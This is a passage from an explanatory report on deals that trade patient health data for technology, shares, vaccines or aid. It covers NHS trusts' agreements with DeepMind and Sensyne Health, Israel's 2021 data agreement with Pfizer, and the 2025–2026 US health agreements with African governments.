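DeepMind kept the algorithms. Powles and Hodson regard the chance to train them as the company's real reward for its work, and warn that it gave DeepMind a lead over competitors. Another firm could ask for the same scans, but would have to repeat the training at its own expense. Powles and Hodson suggest that the NHS instead take a stake in such products, or secure a binding right for all its hospitals to use them free or at a discount.

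Moorfields and University College London later trained an AI model, RETFound, on 1.6 million NHS retinal scans and put it online for free, as Eye on Optics' *Free ophthalmic AI model* (2023) reports. This suggests that Moorfields' alternatives to working with DeepMind improved quickly, though it doesn't prove that Moorfields could have managed without DeepMind in 2016, when the hospital had less experience of machine learning.

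### Shares in Sensyne Health

Sensyne Health analysed patient data with AI to help drug companies develop medicines. In return for de-identified records, it gave trusts shares in the company, yearly payments towards IT and royalties on revenue from the research. This was a more conventional arrangement than providing an app or future software.

Cambridge University Hospitals signed a research deal with Sensyne Health in December 2021. The trust was to receive 4,285,714 shares, or 2.6% of the company, according to its *Ethical application of AI aims to improve patient care and treatment*. With this and other pending deals, NHS trusts would together own 16.2% of Sensyne. Digital Health's *Cambridge University Hospitals pens research deal with Sensyne Health* adds that the trust would also get £350,000 a year for IT and a royalty. By January 2022, Sensyne Health (2022) had told investors that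 its agreements covered 12.9 million patient records in the UK.

The company was already in trouble, and in April it agreed to emergency financing on condition that its shares left AIM, the London market for smaller companies. They left in May. The campaign group medConfidential (2022) wrote to the trusts, saying their shares in the company were worth less than 1% of their value when the partnerships were announced.

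The trusts' accounts show smaller but still severe losses. According to the technology site Fudzilla, Chelsea and Westminster valued its stake at nearly $7 million in March 2021 and at £387,000 in its next report, a fall of more than 90%. Oxford University Hospitals recorded a £9.16 million loss, which it attributed to the falling share price. *Sensyne Health was delisted from AIM* (2022) reports that Great Ormond Street had agreed to take 1,428,571 shares, then worth about £2 million, only months before the collapse.

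These were losses on paper, since the trusts had received the shares in exchange for access to data and had not spent cash on them. But the share price is a poor measure of the data's value because it depends on the company's debts, managers and other customers. A trust could supply excellent records and still end up with nothing. The price also falls when a trust has most reason to worry about its data, because a company running out of money may be sold to new owners with other plans for it. The yearly IT payments were safer because a trust could spend them when they arrived.

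The trusts could terminate their agreements with Sensyne. medConfidential's letter urged them to do so and to make sure the company deleted the patient data it already had, according to Bindmans, the law firm advising the group. Cambridge's deal continued after Sensyne became Arcturis. On a web page called *Our agreement with Arcturis*, the trust presents the 2021 agreement as a contribution to medical research.

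### What the NHS now asks for

After the Royal Free affair, the British government began to define a fair deal. In July 2019 it announced guiding principles and a national centre to advise trusts, in *Creating the right framework to realise the benefits for patients*. NHS England has asked trusts not to give any company exclusive access to their data, a rule that addresses the head start that worried Powles and Hodson.

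In July 2023 NHS England added a Value Sharing Framework. It said trusts had been asking for such different terms that some useful partnerships had stalled or never started. The framework starts from the principle that the cost of access should not prevent good uses of data. According to HTN's *New Value Sharing Framework to "simplify and accelerate" negotiation of terms*, it also tells trusts to try to recover what access costs them.

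According to NHS England's *Practical applications of the Value Sharing Framework* (2023), a trust should seek a share of the value in proportion to what the NHS contributed. A hospital whose doctors label scans and help design a product can ask for more than one that only supplies records. The principle is sensible but hard to apply, because the parties usually sign before anyone knows whether there will be a product or how much of its success will be due to the data.

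NHS England's *A guide to effective NHS data partnerships* advises trusts to agree at the start who will own any intellectual property, and to put this in the contract. It also advises them to price their services, access to the data and the value of the data separately, but leaves the amounts to negotiation. The Royal Free's 2015 agreement mentioned no payment, so it would not have met the guide's advice on pricing.

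NHS England also wants companies and other researchers to work on the data mainly in secure data environments, platforms run to NHS standards, so that hospitals no longer send out copies as the Royal Free did. The campaign group Keep Our NHS Public (2024) objects that this makes access for outside organisations, including companies, the default. Hospitals will apparently keep a say over who uses their patients' records and why, but companies may still sell the resulting products in Britain and abroad.

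## Israel's vaccine data agreement with Pfizer, 2021

In January 2021 Israel's Health Ministry agreed to send the American drug company Pfizer weekly statistics on COVID-19 infections and vaccinations, and Pfizer agreed to deliver vaccine fast enough to keep Israel's vaccination campaign going. Early access mattered more here than it had for the Royal Free, which gained little by getting DeepMind's kidney app early because another hospital had it within months. Nearly every government wanted the vaccine that winter, and early doses could save lives. Many people concluded that Israel had traded its citizens' medical data for priority.

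Most of that data did not exist when the parties signed. Trials had shown that the vaccine protected the people who received it, but not what would happen once most of a country had received it. Nobody knew whether vaccination would produce herd immunity, in which enough people are immune to stop the virus spreading. Israel could find out only by vaccinating on a large scale, so without the doses Pfizer would have had little to study.

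### What the contract promised

The *Real-World Epidemiological Evidence Collaboration Agreement* (Israeli Ministry of Health and Pfizer, 2021) is a binding contract dated 6 January. The ministry published it on 17 January with parts blacked out. The advocacy group Privacy Israel had petitioned for its release, according to *Israel trades Pfizer vaccine doses for medical data* (Ben Zion, 2021).

The preamble to the January agreement refers to an earlier, confidential contract under which Israel bought the vaccine. In section 2.1(f) of that contract, the two sides had already agreed to share information about how Israel distributed and used the doses, and about the benefits. The January agreement specified the details.

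The agreement comes closest to a written exchange of data for doses in a promise about deliveries. As quoted in Globes' *Israel publishes Pfizer vaccine data deal details*, Pfizer promised to deliver at a rate that would let Israel vaccinate quickly enough for "achieving herd immunity and enough data as soon as possible". The promise gives no number of doses, and Business Recorder's *Israel releases data-sharing deal with Pfizer* notes that the agreement does not state specific terms for any such exchange.

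Clause 7.6 does not exclude an exchange of data for speed, though it may seem to. In it, each side warrants that what it provides is "in no way based upon the value or volume of purchases". This wording concerns how much Israel bought, and the clause comes just after a set of promises not to bribe officials. It is unclear what Israel could have claimed if deliveries had slowed, because the whole section on liability is redacted in the published version.

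### What data Pfizer could receive

Exhibit B lists what the ministry had to send each week:

- confirmed cases and cases with symptoms
- hospitalisations, severe or critical cases, patients on ventilators and deaths
- people vaccinated, in total and by age and "other demographic subgroups"
- cases by age and other demographic factors.

All of this data is aggregate, and the ministry already published most of it daily on a public dashboard. Before the agreement's text came out, Jonathan Klinger of the Israel Digital Rights Movement asked in Globes' *What data is Israel actually giving Pfizer* why anyone would need an agreement to share figures that all Israelis could see. One reason is that Pfizer also got joint analysis with the ministry and a share in the publications. Another may be that the agreement's list of data is only a minimum.

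Other parts of the agreement are worded more loosely. Clause 1.8 defines "Project Data" as any de-identified data that the ministry gives Pfizer, which could include a row for each patient. Exhibit A allows further subgroup analyses if both sides agree. *Big data and the pursuit of herd immunity*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), found it unclear whether Pfizer might see individual clinical cases with the names removed. Since most of the minimum data was already public, IAPP thought Pfizer would probably expect more.

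The agreement allowed the ministry to send only anonymised data, and Pfizer had to return and destroy any identifiable information it received by mistake. It defined identifiable information broadly, as any record that someone could trace to a person using reasonable means or publicly available information. Pfizer could use the data only to improve public health, and not in ways that would let insurers or employers discriminate. However, IAPP found no provisions on how Pfizer should keep the data secure. Israel had drafted rules in 2019 on anonymising medical data for research but had not enacted them.

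Under clause 4.3, Pfizer does not have to return or destroy the project data or results, even after the agreement ends. This hardly matters for national case counts that anyone could download, but a government sharing more sensitive data, such as person-level records, should not copy the clause.

The two sides planned to publish their findings jointly. If they could not agree on a paper within a reasonable time, clause 9.1 let each publish separately after showing the other a draft. The other side could correct facts and ask for the removal of its confidential information, and senior officials would discuss any dispute. The ministry also kept the right to analyse its own data and publish independently, which protected the public because a company studying its own product has a reason to delay bad results.

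Besides the liability section, the blacked-out parts include the date of the supply contract, the names of some signatories and the number of days each side had to review a draft paper. CTech's *Responding to calls for transparency, Israel publishes contract of data-sharing vaccine deal* reported that the redactions appeared to concern only commercial and operational matters. Clause 5.1 let the ministry publish the agreement only with redactions that both it and Pfizer accepted. The ministry did not publish the supply contract, which presumably set the price and the delivery schedule.

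### Did the data buy the doses?

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that the data agreement helped Israel get doses early. He told Israelis in January that he had reached a deal with Pfizer's chief executive to speed up deliveries, and that Israel would share statistics with Pfizer and the world. But Netanyahu faced an election in March, and the vaccination drive was central to the campaign, so he had a reason to present the early doses as his own achievement.

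Israel's head start in vaccination came before the January data agreement, so the agreement cannot explain it. The first shipment arrived on 9 December 2020, according to JNS's *Israeli Health Ministry publishes data-sharing contract inked with Pfizer* (2021), and vaccination began on 20 December. *Israel's rapid rollout of vaccinations for COVID-19* (Rosen, Waitzberg and Israeli, 2021) reports about 949,000 doses given by the end of the year, a week before the date on the agreement. That was 11 doses for every 100 people, compared with 3.5 in Bahrain, the next highest, and 1.4 in the United Kingdom.

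The supply contract is harder to dismiss, because it contained the earlier promise to share information. Rosen and colleagues think drug companies probably saw Israel as a place to show that a rapid rollout could work and to measure its effects. They also list the prime minister's personal involvement, a skilled purchasing department and a willingness to pay more.

The January agreement may have done more for later deliveries. At the end of December it was unclear when the next shipments would come or how large they would be, and there was talk of pausing first doses. Rosen and colleagues write that the agreement "appears to have played a role" in expanding supply from January. They were well placed to judge because one of the three worked at the ministry, but his job also gave him a stake in how the story looked. Ben Zion, reporting for the Associated Press that month, could not establish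 whether the quantity or pace of deliveries had changed.

**Price.** Neither side disclosed what Israel paid. *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*, a comparison of nine countries, cites an Israeli broadcaster's figure of $23.50 a dose, against $15 to $20 in the European Union and the United States. CTech's figure of $47 "per vaccine" is the same price for the two doses each person needed, although CTech calls it double what most countries paid. JNS reports $237.5 million for 8 million doses, or almost $30 each. On any of these figures, Israel paid more than the European Union and the United States, so it did not get a discount for its data.

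Israel has about 9.3 million people, and the 10 million doses it expected were less than 1% of the 1.3 billion that Pfizer planned to make in 2021. Pfizer could therefore supply Israel early without making larger customers wait long, which it could not have done for Germany or Japan.

Israel authorised the vaccine within days of the American regulator, while the European Union was still deciding. Four non-profit health funds cover all permanent residents, employ their own nurses and keep electronic records. They could find everyone over 60, book appointments and use a shipment quickly. An Israeli official told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that Israel's national, computerised campaign had appealed to Pfizer. Staff entered every vaccination in a national registry and in the patient's medical record.

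Israel's readiness to vaccinate is hard to separate from its data as an explanation for its early access, because the same records helped the health funds give the doses and made it possible to measure their effects. Pfizer might have favoured Israel even without a data agreement, since the health funds, the ministry and university researchers were likely to study the campaign anyway.

The best test of whether the data mattered would be to compare Israel with another small, rich country that offered Pfizer the same price but no data. Most of the obvious candidates are in the European Union, whose members bought vaccine together and could not outbid one another. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether Israel needed to offer data to get early doses, since its money, small size and readiness might have been enough. The data probably did help Israel keep its supply going after January.

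Few, if any, other governments seem to have made the same bargain. In January 2021, Rosen and colleagues described the agreement as "somewhat unique". IAPP expected other countries to share data with vaccine makers too, but named none. Israel seems to have made the offer more than once, since Netanyahu said it would also share data with Moderna, another American vaccine maker. The Petrie-Flom Center (2021), a health-law centre at Harvard, noted that the government had not published its agreement with Moderna.

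Such an offer would have lost value quickly in any case, because once many countries had vaccinated most of their people, Pfizer could get results from any of them. Israel's lead was also brief. Rosen, Hartal and Waitzberg (2024) report in *The Israeli health system’s rapid responses during the COVID-19 pandemic* that more than half of Israelis had received a first dose by the end of February 2021. By 30 June, Canada, Chile, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom had overtaken Israel on that measure. But Israel's lead came during a severe winter wave, when getting vaccinated a few months earlier mattered.

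### What the vaccine studies found

The ministry and Pfizer published a joint study in the *Lancet* in 2021. It covered Israel's 6.5 million residents aged 16 and over from 24 January to 3 April. By the end, 72% of them were fully vaccinated, meaning at least a week past their second dose. About 92 of every 100,000 unvaccinated people tested positive each day, compared with about 3 of every 100,000 fully vaccinated people. After adjusting for age, sex and calendar week, the researchers estimated that two doses prevented 95.3% of infections and 96.7% of deaths. About 95% of the virus samples tested appeared to be the Alpha variant, which spread more easily than earlier forms, so the study also showed that the vaccine worked against it.

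The study was not randomized, so vaccinated people may have differed from unvaccinated people in other ways, such as how carefully they avoided infection. Vaccinated people were also exempt from testing after travelling abroad or meeting an infected person. The researchers acknowledged that this exemption could hide some infections without symptoms and make the vaccine look better at preventing them.

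Cases among people over 65, who had been vaccinated first, started to fall steeply in mid-January, three or four weeks before cases among those aged 16 to 24. Israel was in lockdown for part of the period, which might also have reduced infections, but a lockdown affects every age group at once. The difference in timing is therefore good evidence that the vaccine caused much of the fall.

The agreement's stated purpose was to determine whether Israel would reach herd immunity at a certain level of vaccination, but the paper did not settle this. The researchers thought that Israel might not reach herd immunity without vaccinating some children under 16, and that new variants could raise the level of vaccination required.

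Clalit, the largest of the four health funds, ran a separate study. According to the summary in the European Academy of Neurology's *BNT162b2 mRNA COVID-19 vaccine in a nationwide mass vaccination setting*, the researchers matched people vaccinated between 20 December and 1 February one-to-one with unvaccinated people who had similar demographic and clinical characteristics. The table compares the joint study's estimates for two doses with Clalit's, which are taken from a Johns Hopkins review of the Clalit study.

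| Outcome prevented | Ministry and Pfizer | Clalit |
|---|---|---|
| Any infection | 95.3% | 92% |
| Infection with symptoms | 97.0% | 94% |
| Hospitalisation | 97.2% | 87% |
| Severe disease | 97.5% | 92% |

Clalit did not need the Pfizer agreement to get this data, because it used its own members' records. Those records also let Clalit compare more similar people by matching them on existing illnesses, while the joint study adjusted only for age, sex and week. But Clalit's study needed many vaccinated people, and some of them received their doses after 6 January, so Clalit may have benefited indirectly if the agreement sped up deliveries.

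The world would probably have learned much the same about the vaccine from Israel if Pfizer had sold it the doses without a data agreement. Within 18 months of the vaccine's American approval, Israeli researchers had produced 80 papers on its safety and effectiveness that ranked among the most cited 1%, according to Rosen, Hartal and Waitzberg. Most drew on detailed individual records from the health funds, hospitals and the ministry.

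### Permission and ethics approval

The Petrie-Flom Center pointed out that nobody had to sign a consent form before the ministry shared data with Pfizer. Refusing the vaccine would not have kept Israelis out of the weekly figures, which counted everyone who tested positive. They learned the terms only after the government had agreed to them. Icelanders, by contrast, had months of public debate before their parliament voted on the database, and they could then opt out of it.

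Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, a digital privacy expert at the Israel Democracy Institute, questioned the ethics of a deal that could bring Pfizer millions in profits. She also warned that Israeli citizens would bear the risk if someone hacked the data. Her warning would apply fully to person-level records, but it applies less to the weekly counts, since a hacker would learn little from them that the ministry had not already published.

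The ministry said in its defence that Pfizer would receive only statistics. Israeli law partly supported this defence. Globes reported that anonymous medical information belongs to the organisation that collected it, and that most Israeli health organisations already gave companies or universities access to findings from such data in return for money or cooperation. American officials had taken a similar view of studies using Iceland's database.

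Aggregate data can expose people if the groups are small. In the joint study, 36 unvaccinated people aged 16 to 44 died over ten weeks, or fewer than four a week nationwide. If the ministry had split those weekly deaths by town or religious community, many entries would have described one person, whom neighbours or local newspaper readers could have recognised. The agreement did not specify which demographic factors the ministry would use, but its ban on identifiable information should have excluded such a table.

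Ziv Ofek, whose company MDClone makes software for analysing medical data, told Globes that a safer method would be for Pfizer to send questions and for someone inside the Israeli health system to look up the answers, so that the records never left the system. The agreement allowed something like this, since it let the ministry run analyses itself and share the results.

It is uncertain whether Pfizer received anything more detailed than counts. The joint study's methods section says the researchers used only aggregate data without personal identifiers. Its data-sharing statement, however, refers to "individual-level data used in this study" that was too sensitive to release. The most likely explanation is that ministry staff produced the counts from individual records, but the paper does not specify who saw which files. Eight of its authors held Pfizer stock and stock options.

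Israel's Supreme Helsinki Committee, which approves clinical trials, announced that the project needed its approval under the country's rules on human trials. The ministry replied that the collaboration was neither research nor a clinical trial and did not need any committee's approval, according to Ravia, Hammer and Shoval (2021), in *Israel Discloses its Agreement with Pfizer*.

The ministry could reasonably argue that the weekly counts were not research, since health authorities have to track infections in an epidemic and Israel's public health law already required laboratories to report test results. But it is hard to accept that none of the project was research. The agreement set out a research aim and planned publications in medical journals, and Netanyahu had described the country as a testing laboratory for the vaccine. Senior ministry managers later reviewed the plan for the joint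 study, found that it met the ministry's own guidelines for research on people, and decided that it did not need a full ethical review. The ministry was therefore judging a project it was part of, which independent committees are meant to prevent.

Nadav Davidovitch, a public health professor who advised the government on the pandemic, supported giving the data to Pfizer and the World Health Organization (WHO), but he called the data "a gold mine" and told Globes that Israel should have charged Pfizer for it. The government could answer that Israel received doses earlier in exchange. The supply contract is secret, so Israelis have no way to check how much earlier the doses came.

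### Who had to wait

Each dose that Israel received early was unavailable to other countries that week. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, called the arrangement a "shady, under-the-table deal" and said that poorer countries would be left behind. That January the head of the WHO, without naming Israel, had asked drug companies and rich countries to stop making bilateral deals, because they undermined a United Nations-backed programme to share vaccine more widely.

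Supporters replied that everyone would benefit from the results, and Israeli studies did influence vaccination policy in the United States and elsewhere. Globes also reported that Pfizer did not expect anyone to miss 10 million doses, since North America and Europe were struggling to use the ones they had. That may have been true in December, but by mid-January Pfizer was temporarily cutting deliveries to Europe while it upgraded production, Daily Sabah reported. No public evidence shows that Pfizer diverted Europe's doses to Israel.

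By 18 January, Israel had given more than 2 million doses, while Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza had received none. Israel was vaccinating its Arab citizens and the Palestinian residents of East Jerusalem, but said it was not responsible for Palestinians elsewhere. The Palestinians and major human rights groups said Israel was responsible for them as the occupying power. The Palestinian prime minister accused Israel of racism, though he had not publicly asked it for vaccines. Israel's health minister, Yuli Edelstein, said Israel would consider helping after it had looked after its own citizens.

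Davidovitch argued that Israel should share its doses for practical as well as ethical reasons, because tens of thousands of West Bank Palestinians worked in Israel and its settlements. Their vaccination also mattered to what Pfizer wanted to learn about herd immunity, because unvaccinated workers could carry the virus back into Israel. A study that covered only the vaccinated population would have left out some of the people who could spread it.

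## United States health agreements with African governments, 2025–2026

In September 2025 the US State Department launched the America First Global Health Strategy, which makes health aid conditional on access to the receiving country's health data and, in many cases, to samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria. By October 2026, 36 governments, 25 of them African, had signed agreements, according to *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, a list kept by Public Citizen. The American advocacy group sued the State Department for the agreements' texts.

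Most of these African governments were negotiating to keep medicines that their patients already took, whereas Israel had approached Pfizer as a rich customer that wanted a new vaccine before others got it. The new technology in the African deals consists mostly of tests, vaccines and treatments that American companies may later develop from the samples.

### Aid, data and samples

For decades the United States paid for much of Africa's HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment with few conditions, through the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the HIV programme PEPFAR. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID and severely cut PEPFAR. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised that future aid would work "in a way that directly benefits the American people", according to ProPublica's *Digital Colonialism*. The US Chamber of Commerce and five large drug companies co-sponsored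 the launch of the new aid strategy.

A deal can have three parts. The memorandum of understanding (MoU) sets out the funding, usually for five years, and commits the African government to spend more of its own money on health. A data-sharing agreement gives American officials access to health data systems, and a specimen-sharing agreement covers samples and genetic sequences from outbreaks. Most governments also agreed to recognise the US drug regulator's approvals during outbreaks, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Administration Global Health Agreements*. This recognition could bring American medicines to their patients sooner, and it helps American manufacturers sell them.

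These deals are barters because the documents tie the aid to the data and samples. Under the U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), a leaked template, a country that fails to send samples risks changes to its aid or the end of the whole MoU. Kenya's data agreement lets Kenya restrict access to the data if the United States cuts its funding, according to People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7 year data sharing agreement*.

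The governments were getting less American health funding than before, and on stricter terms. Uganda is to receive up to $1.7 billion over five years, with the amount falling every year. A researcher at the charity Partners in Health, cited by ProPublica, calculates that Uganda's American health funding in 2030 will be 45% lower than when Trump returned to office.

Judging by the wording, the African governments' duty to send samples may also be more binding than the United States' promise of money. The specimen template uses the treaty terms "Parties" and "shall", whereas the MoUs with Ethiopia and Uganda, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, refer to "Participants", a term used in non-binding texts. Neither side could easily enforce the template, though, because it leaves disputes to consultations between the two governments.

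### Logins to health records

Uganda gave the United States direct, real-time access to nine health data systems for seven years. The systems include the country's central store of health information, its laboratory data and the system that manages individual patients' electronic records. American officials and their contractors get logins "or other secure access mechanisms". Yet the agreement allows only aggregate data to be shared, with nothing that identifies a person. ProPublica found an exception for "sensitive personal data", which applies if the patients consent, there is an international health emergency and no other method would be timely and accurate.

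American users can have logins and still be limited to aggregate data only if the software shows them totals and hides individual records. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan digital rights lawyer, questions whether Uganda's systems can do that. Stephanie Psaki, who coordinated global health security under President Biden, doubts that anyone could, in six months, safely connect systems built separately over 20 years. UK Biobank's platform had a similar gap because it did not check exports.

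Kenya's agreement appears narrower. Kenya promises "aggregate-level data from aggregate systems, dashboards, and reporting tools", and the two governments must agree on a list of systems, users and levels of access, according to The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal*. The United States was to invest $175 million in data systems. But People Daily reports that Kenya agreed only to minimise the release of individual-level data, which implies that some might be released.

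Uganda or Kenya could threaten to disable the logins, which would give them some leverage because the Americans want current data. But a government that did this while still receiving aid would risk losing it.

### Duration, safeguards and penalties

The American templates set a term of 25 years for both data and samples. Public Citizen notes that the data was supposed to be used only to monitor programmes lasting five years or less. An extra year or two might help auditors check the final accounts, but that cannot justify 25 years. Most governments bargained the term down, some to seven or ten years.

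Human Rights Watch reviewed the MoUs with Ethiopia, Kenya, Liberia, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda. It reports that most last five to ten years and Rwanda's lasts 25. Public Citizen found that all the specimen agreements it could check, and most of the data agreements, ran for less than 25 years, so Rwanda's 25-year term probably applies to data rather than specimens.

The term for samples is 25 years, but under the template either side can leave with a year's notice once the MoU has ended. The United States may still keep using any samples it already has.

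Legal protection for patients varies by country. Uganda's MoU requires all data activities to comply with Ugandan data-protection law. In Kenya's MoU, the requirements to follow Kenyan law and get the data commissioner's agreement cover only information shared in audits. Liberia and Mozambique have no comprehensive data-protection law, and Human Rights Watch warns that patients there may therefore never learn that someone has seen their records.

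The United States can demand any data it needs to audit up to 5% of health facilities (4% in Mozambique), chosen at random. All seven governments must also supply data showing that they comply with the Helms Amendment, which bars American aid from paying for abortion as a method of family planning. Uganda allows American officials to make unannounced visits to clinics. A donor has good reason to check how its money is spent, but exposing abortion records is dangerous. Human Rights Watch also fears that officials in countries such as Mozambique, which permits abortion up to 12 weeks, will restrict legal abortions to protect their funding.

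The aid at risk ranges from $124 million in Liberia to $1.8 billion in Nigeria. If the United States reduces the aid, it need only make "best efforts" to give Ethiopia, Mozambique and Rwanda 180 days' notice and Nigeria a year's notice. Uganda negotiated a joint review and 180 days to fix a problem, with cuts as "a measure of last resort". Public Citizen found that Lesotho had removed the penalty for withholding samples.

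Uganda got worse financial terms than Kenya. It loses two dollars of aid for every dollar it underspends on health, while Kenya loses one. Secrecy made it hard for governments to learn what their neighbours had won. The State Department posted five of the agreements on 13 March 2026 and took them down days later. It told ProPublica that it was "protecting sensitive negotiations". It has since released more texts, but Public Citizen reports that these do not include the data-sharing agreements.

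### The promise to "prioritize"

Under the specimen template, a country must start sending samples within five days of an American request. The United States may pass them to up to ten American companies or other organisations. If someone develops a medicine, vaccine or test "primarily" from those samples, the US government "shall prioritize any request" from the country "immediately behind the U.S. Government's domestic need".

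This form of priority access could help in an epidemic, because it should put the country ahead of others that sent no samples. But Americans would come first, and in a pandemic their needs could take many months to meet. The promise also depends on available funds and American law. The country must pay for the product, and the United States offers only "best efforts" to get the country a price no higher than the United States pays.

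The word "primarily" weakens the promise further. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* points out that many vaccines combine material from several samples. The United States could therefore argue that no country's samples were the main source, and that it owes nobody priority.

The promise also comes from a government that may not own the product, and the companies that receive the samples promise nothing. In Iceland, by contrast, the offer of free medicines came from Roche, the company that would have sold them.

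Public Citizen compared seven signed specimen agreements with the template and found that four kept the section on benefits unchanged. Uganda got a promise that the United States "will facilitate access proportional to country needs". Nigeria got a commitment to help it obtain "priority access" and donated products, according to ProPublica. Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda also gained the right to know when the United States passes on their samples, but their agreements dropped the limit of ten recipients, so more companies may get the samples.

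### The American case for the terms

The State Department says it needs the data to improve care in the countries it funds and to protect Americans from outbreaks. Trump administration officials considered it wasteful that PEPFAR had built its own data systems alongside those of each health ministry. They also want governments to pay for more of their own health care, so that programmes do not depend on American taxpayers for ever. Several experts told ProPublica that reducing this dependence has broad support.

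American officials say little has changed on privacy. Susan Burns, the head of the US mission in Nairobi, said "we are just putting on paper the many policies we have had for years", according to Semafor's *Kenya pushes back as US eyes more African health deals*. A State Department spokesman told ProPublica that the agreements cover only "aggregated, de-identified data" and that the US government receives no personally identifiable information. However, de-identified data is not necessarily aggregated and can still have a row for each patient. PEPFAR's anonymised data also came from its own separate systems, whereas Uganda's logins give access to the government's patient records.

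The US embassy in Zimbabwe called its conditions "very reasonable", according to allAfrica (2026). It listed a Zimbabwean contribution to the costs, financial transparency and samples during outbreaks, which countries have long shared so that scientists can respond quickly. It called the claim that it wanted Zimbabweans' personal data "categorically false", and said Zimbabweans had benefited from American research through decades of American treatments and vaccines. But the list left out access to data systems, which the standard terms require. The US may have been talking about the data it intended to take, and Zimbabwe about the data the US would be able to access.

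### Zimbabwe, Ghana, Kenya and Zambia

| Country | American money over five years | Response | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $365 million | Rejected the deal | US health programmes ended in September 2026 |
| Ghana | $109 million | Rejected the deal and sought a new one | No known agreement |
| Kenya | $1.6 billion | Signed, then faced lawsuits at home | High Court declared the deal void in December 2026 |
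| Zambia | $1.5 billion | Resisted the first draft | Signed a revised deal in October 2026 |

Zimbabwe's government turned down the deal in February 2026, partly because of the requirements on data and samples. Its spokesman, Nick Mangwana, said that Zimbabwe would supply "the raw materials for scientific discovery without any assurance" that its people could get the resulting products (Zimba, 2026, *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal*). That was a fair description, given the wording of the template.

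After Zimbabwe rejected the agreement, the US embassy confirmed in September that all US health funding for the country would stop at the end of the month, according to Mutsaka (2026), in *A data-sharing clause derailed US-Zimbabwe health talks*. The rejected offer was worth an average of $73 million a year, and PEPFAR had supplied most of the country's HIV drugs. More than 95% of Zimbabweans with HIV were receiving treatment, the US ambassador said in The Zimbabwean's *US ends health programmes in Zimbabwe after government rejects MOU* (2026). Zimbabwe kept control of its records and samples, but it now has to find other money for the drugs, which patients need for life.

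Local media reported that Namibia also rejected some of the clauses. In September, the United States said it would phase out its HIV funding there. Zimba notes that neither government publicly connected the funding decision to the rejection.

Arnold Kavaarpuo, the head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission, took part in the country's talks with the United States. He objected that the Americans wanted dashboards, reporting tools and data models as well as the data, and could have identified individuals when they thought it necessary. Arab News' *Ghana becomes the latest African country to reject a US health deal* quotes him as saying that this meant "outsourcing the health data architecture of the country to a foreign body". According to DW, the deal would also have broken Ghana's data-protection and public health laws and bypassed parliament, which must ratify such agreements.

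Ghana had less to lose than Zimbabwe. The United States offered it an average of about $22 million a year, less than a quarter of the $96 million in American health aid Ghana received in 2024, according to GhanaWeb's *Ghana rejects 109m US health aid deal over data privacy concerns*. Ghana let the American deadline of 24 April 2026 pass (GhanaWeb, 2026). It asked for a new agreement but does not appear on Public Citizen's list of signatories, so it has so far kept control of its data but not obtained better terms.

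Kenya was the first country to sign, on 4 December 2025. The United States promised it $1.6 billion, and Kenya agreed to add $850 million of its own. According to Public Citizen, a health ministry official said that Kenya had not negotiated a specimen-sharing agreement and had chosen joint testing of outbreak samples instead, so the United States was evidently willing to do without the standard sample terms in at least one large deal.

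Senator Okiya Omtatah and the Consumer Federation of Kenya challenged the agreement in court. The federation argued that Kenyan courts could not recall the data or control its use once it was abroad, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026). The High Court suspended the agreement on 19 December 2025.

The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension on 12 May 2026 and gave its reasons in October. The government had told the judges that about 1.4 million Kenyans relied on the programmes, and that interruptions to treatment could breed drug-resistant HIV and tuberculosis. The judges agreed that some patients might die, "which is an irreversible consequence" (allAfrica, 2026). They stressed that no court had yet found the deal unconstitutional. Both loss of privacy and loss of life were irreversible harms, and the judges understandably gave more weight to loss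 of life.

On 8 December 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court declared both the health framework and the data-sharing agreement void with immediate effect. According to KELIN (2026), a Kenyan advocacy group, she held that the framework was not a treaty but did bind Kenya, and that the government could not make such a commitment without meaningful public participation. ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) reports that she refused the government's request for a 30-day suspension to consult diplomats and legislators.

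Early accounts differ on whether she also objected to the data terms. KELIN attributes the ruling on both agreements to the flawed process. *Court declares Kenya US health funding deal unconstitutional* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reports that the government failed to meet constitutional requirements on medical privacy. Kenya could hold consultations and sign the same terms again if only the process was at fault, but the two governments will have to rewrite the terms if they breach the right to privacy.

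The ruling puts the American money in doubt, and it cannot retrieve data copied while the deal was in force. It also supports the warning Munga and Mosero (2026) gave in March, in *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, that American agreements would last only if they respected national data-protection laws.

**Zambia.** The first American draft made health aid depend on a separate pact, which reportedly required reforms to Zambia's mining sector. When Zambia did not engage with the pact, American negotiators suspended the health talks in December 2025. According to Human Rights Watch, a leaked memo prepared for Rubio discussed "the potential use of sticks", including publicly withdrawing support "on a massive scale".

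Ten months later, on 8 October, Zambia signed an agreement with the United States on better terms. Its health minister, Roma Chilengi, said the revised text did not mention sample sharing and that the clauses on individual health data had been "completely removed". Chilengi also said the United States would provide $1.5 billion, compared with the $1 billion package reported in March.

Zambia's case is the best evidence that a government could refuse the terms on data and samples and still get the money. It is less clear that other governments could do the same, because Zambia has minerals that the United States wants, and the public doesn't know what, if anything, it conceded on them. The minister may also have overstated the change. In December, Patnaik (2026) introduced a compilation in *A Closer Look* of clauses on samples and biological data from the Nigerian and Zambian agreements, which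 suggests that Zambia's agreement still contains some relevant wording.

### Sharing samples through the WHO

Governments can also bargain together over samples. In December 2006 Indonesia decided to stop sending flu viruses to the World Health Organization's surveillance network. Indonesia was then the country worst affected by H5N1, a flu strain that many experts thought would cause the next pandemic, and vaccine makers needed its viruses. Indonesia objected, much as Zimbabwe did two decades later, that nothing guaranteed it access to vaccines made from its samples.

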